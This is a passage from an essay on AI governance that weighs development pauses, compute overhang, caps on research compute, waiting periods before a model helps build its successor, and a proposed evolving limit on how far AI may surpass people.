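Critics of pauses object that chips keep accumulating while development is stopped, so development restarts faster than before. Carlsmith calls this build-up an "overhang" and worries about its effects on a society that hasn't adapted to the progress it makes possible. The AI Futures Project calls the unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that AI could advance very quickly if an international agreement collapsed.

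Gan assumes that a developer has four times as much compute after a one-year pause and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If the developer uses the same share of its compute for research as before, it would work twice as fast. If compute kept doubling every six months through a five-year pause, it would grow about 1,000-fold and research would restart about 32 times as fast.

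One reply is to limit how much compute developers may use for research when they restart. The extra chips then help, because developers can use most of them for safety work while development continues at its old pace. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if development resumes at its old pace and 20 per cent if it resumes with its full share of compute, although the second pause also starts six weeks later. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends capping research compute instead of a six-month pause in training.

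This works only if somebody can still enforce the limit when the pause ends. A regulator can do so in a planned restart, but probably nobody can after an international agreement collapses. The limit also gets harder to enforce as compute grows. After five years, a developer could follow its original path with about one chip in 2,000, which would be easy to hide.

For that situation, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction". Carlsmith describes a related idea, in which countries build data centres to be vulnerable to attack if cooperation breaks down. Each country would risk losing its chips if it tried to race ahead. The hardwired pause avoids some of the danger by stopping the production of chips that can train frontier models.

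Neither approach stops people from developing new ideas. The AI Futures Project notes that even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, researchers could find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies could prepare training data in advance. Progress therefore seems likely to speed up somewhat after a pause, which strengthens the case for improving safeguards before the restart.

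### Limits on pace

Tripwires and risk ceilings require somebody to judge how dangerous a model is, but a limit on pace can slow development without that judgement. One of the AI Futures Project's options would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety work, so if they used that work to improve capabilities, their competitors would benefit too.

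Another option would ban the use of any model in AI research until nine months after its training ended. As with a tripwire, people can agree on this rule without agreeing on a forecast. The more AI would otherwise speed up its own development, the greater the ban's effect would be. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the existential risk each company creates, for example 1 per cent a month, which would again require someone to judge the danger. Outside assessors would estimate the risk, and the group expects companies to put pressure on them.

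Gan contrasts a compute rule, which fixes when new capabilities arrive and lets the risk vary, with a ceiling, which fixes the maximum hazard and lets the delay vary. A regulator worried mainly about losing the lead would prefer the compute rule, and one worried mainly about catastrophe would prefer the ceiling.

#### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei wants the law to require his 60-to-90-day wait for any much more capable model. Lotz reports that Anthropic's 14-day version applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Safety, alignment and security work are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

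When each model helps to build the next, a wait limits how fast new models can follow one another. The table shows the maximum speed under each wait and the most that the wait could add to the time needed to build a model.

| Wait | Most models in such a chain per year | Added to a 120-day development time | Added to a 30-day development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12% | 47% |
| 60 days | 6 | 50% | 200% |
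| 90 days | 4 | 75% | 300% |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 228% | 913% |

Progress would usually be delayed by less than the length of the wait, because developers could keep working with older models in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, delaying progress by a year would take a 21-month wait. A 14-day wait is therefore mainly a way to test the procedure. Even a 90-day wait would make a large difference only if AI were dramatically speeding up its own development. A wait limits how often models can build on each other, but not how much more capable each one may be than the last.

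Pace limits can make tripwires more reliable. If capability doubles every 60 days and stopping takes 90 days, the margin formula sets the trigger at 35 per cent of the capability limit. If a pace limit lengthens the doubling time to 120 days, the trigger can rise to 59 per cent. The developer can then do more work before it has to stop, with the same protection against passing the capability limit.

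#### The evolving limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how far AI may surpass people. They argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned with human values. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Unlike a waiting period, which only slows AI development, this limit would restrict how capable AI may become.

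They combine this limit with the safeguard condition OpenAI proposed for each capability threshold, which starts with monitoring. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the idea builds on an essay by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold. If developers also agreed on the required tests in advance, this could become a real condition for restarting.

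The essay doesn't say where the first threshold would be or who would check compliance. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also points out that perplexity, the proposed measure of capability, misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more capable without approaching the threshold.

An evolving limit also has the same problem as the northern cod limit, because somebody has to decide when the evidence justifies moving it. OpenAI would rely on standards shared among developers, all of whom would gain commercially from a higher limit. Amodei would give public agencies or licensed testers the power to block training or deployment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should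 be, but he doesn't propose how society should decide.
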